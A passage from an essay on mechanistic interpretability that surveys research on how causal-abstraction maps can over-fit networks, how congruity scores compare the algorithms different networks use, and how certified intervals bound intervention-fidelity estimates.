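An existence proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map, so they also ran experiments. In the first, small networks learned the task above, with lists of four numbers in place of letters. Linear maps found L and R easily in the early layers but much less well in the third. This pattern might suggest where the network stores the two variables. But with a more powerful map, the accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The same kind of map reached over 80% on a network with random parameters, which had not learned anything. (The algorithm that keeps the first letter was right only about half the time with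 every map. Sutter and colleagues think that their map was not powerful enough for it.)

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, which had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom were at the bar. Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet Sutter and colleagues found maps with perfect accuracy for models of every size when the parameters were still random. These networks break the fifth assumption, so this result goes beyond what the theorem covers.

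The model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, while the linear map's accuracy improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

### Restricting the map, or accepting several explanations

One response is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't act as a lookup table, so when it succeeds, more of the computation has probably happened in the network. The restriction can also give evidence about which variables a network uses. In Othello-GPT, for example, a linear probe could recover whether a disc was "mine" or "yours" much better than whether it was black or white.

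It is hard to justify allowing only linear maps, because networks are nonlinear and there is no general reason for them to store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The dilemma in their title is that we may miss such information if we allow only linear maps, but will find whatever we look for if we allow any map. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the language model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case which maps to allow.

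Testing the map on new material seems a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map had low accuracy, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. New test sentences that reused names from training did not expose this problem, so researchers have to judge how new the material must be. Comparison with an untrained network also helps, as it did with the nonlinear probes of Othello-GPT.

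Méloux and colleagues discuss other ways to narrow down the explanations. One is to choose the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Another is to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify anything it leaves out.

We could instead accept that a network has several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If we want an explanation so that we can predict and control a network, any explanation that lets us do that may be good enough.

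I find this reply convincing only up to a point, because explanations that agree about normal running can disagree about repairs.

If an engineer wants to remove a behaviour, they might disable the circuit that explains it. Running that circuit alone can show that it is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that it is the only circuit that can. If 84 other circuits can also produce the behaviour, some of them may still do so after the first is disabled.

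### Comparing networks without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to Méloux and colleagues by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all these networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They take each of the two networks and make a variant of it by changing parts that don't affect the task. Then they check whether the first network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, and do the same for the second network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation turns one into the other with little error. If both networks use the same algorithm, a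 network's own variant should have no advantage, and each check should succeed about half the time. If s is the average number of successes per pair of checks, their score is

congruity = 1 − |s − 1|.

It is 1 when each check succeeds half the time and 0 when both always succeed.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour was nearly the same. Congruity was high between networks made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The method therefore detected differences that a list of invariances would mostly miss.

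Earlier researchers had found that, on the task with Ann and Tom, GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that uses the same algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also prove a bound on the distance between two interpretations:

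d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + e.

Here d_repr is the difference between the two networks' activations, and e combines several sources of error, such as differences between their outputs. Each κ measures how much networks that implement the same interpretation can differ. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, so κ is large and the bound is of little use. If the maps are unrestricted, as in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, almost any network implements any interpretation, so κ is as large as it can be.

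The method doesn't require describing the algorithm, but it still depends on the other choices. Making variants requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter, and for the language models, Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that others had found. If many circuits fit equally well, choosing a different one might change the score.

### How far to trust a score

All these tests estimate a percentage from a limited number of interventions, and experimenters often check the results as they come in. An experimenter who checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 swaps and stops when the percentage looks good will overstate it more often than an ordinary confidence interval allows for. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks, but the experimenter must first state which inputs and interventions the percentage averages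 over.

That choice matters a great deal. Asiaee compressed a network that reads handwritten digits by reducing one layer from 512 neurons to 256, and treated the compressed network as an explanation of the original. In both networks, each test replaced some of the remaining neurons' values with those from a run on another image, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. The table shows how often they did for different chances of replacing each value.

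| How the smaller layer was made | 10% chance of copying | 50% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the neurons that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge neurons | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep neurons at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With mild interventions, even a random half of the neurons agrees with the original 95.4% of the time. High agreement is therefore weak evidence for a particular explanation unless the interventions are strong enough to make bad explanations fail.

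Asiaee's tighter intervals reduce the number of tests needed to check such claims. For the first method in the table, 64 tests were enough to establish at least 90% agreement under mild interventions, compared with 1,141 for a simpler interval. Experimenters can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to cause failures, as long as they reweight the results to estimate the average they originally stated.

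Asiaee copied a circuit's activations from GPT-2's run on a normal sentence into its run on a corrupted one, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. A circuit of three attention heads restored 96.4% on average, and one of thirteen heads restored 97.2%. Both passed a test for restoring at least 95%. More data would narrow the intervals around these figures but wouldn't settle which circuit is the model's mechanism. Asiaee likewise says the method solves the problem of estimation but not identification.
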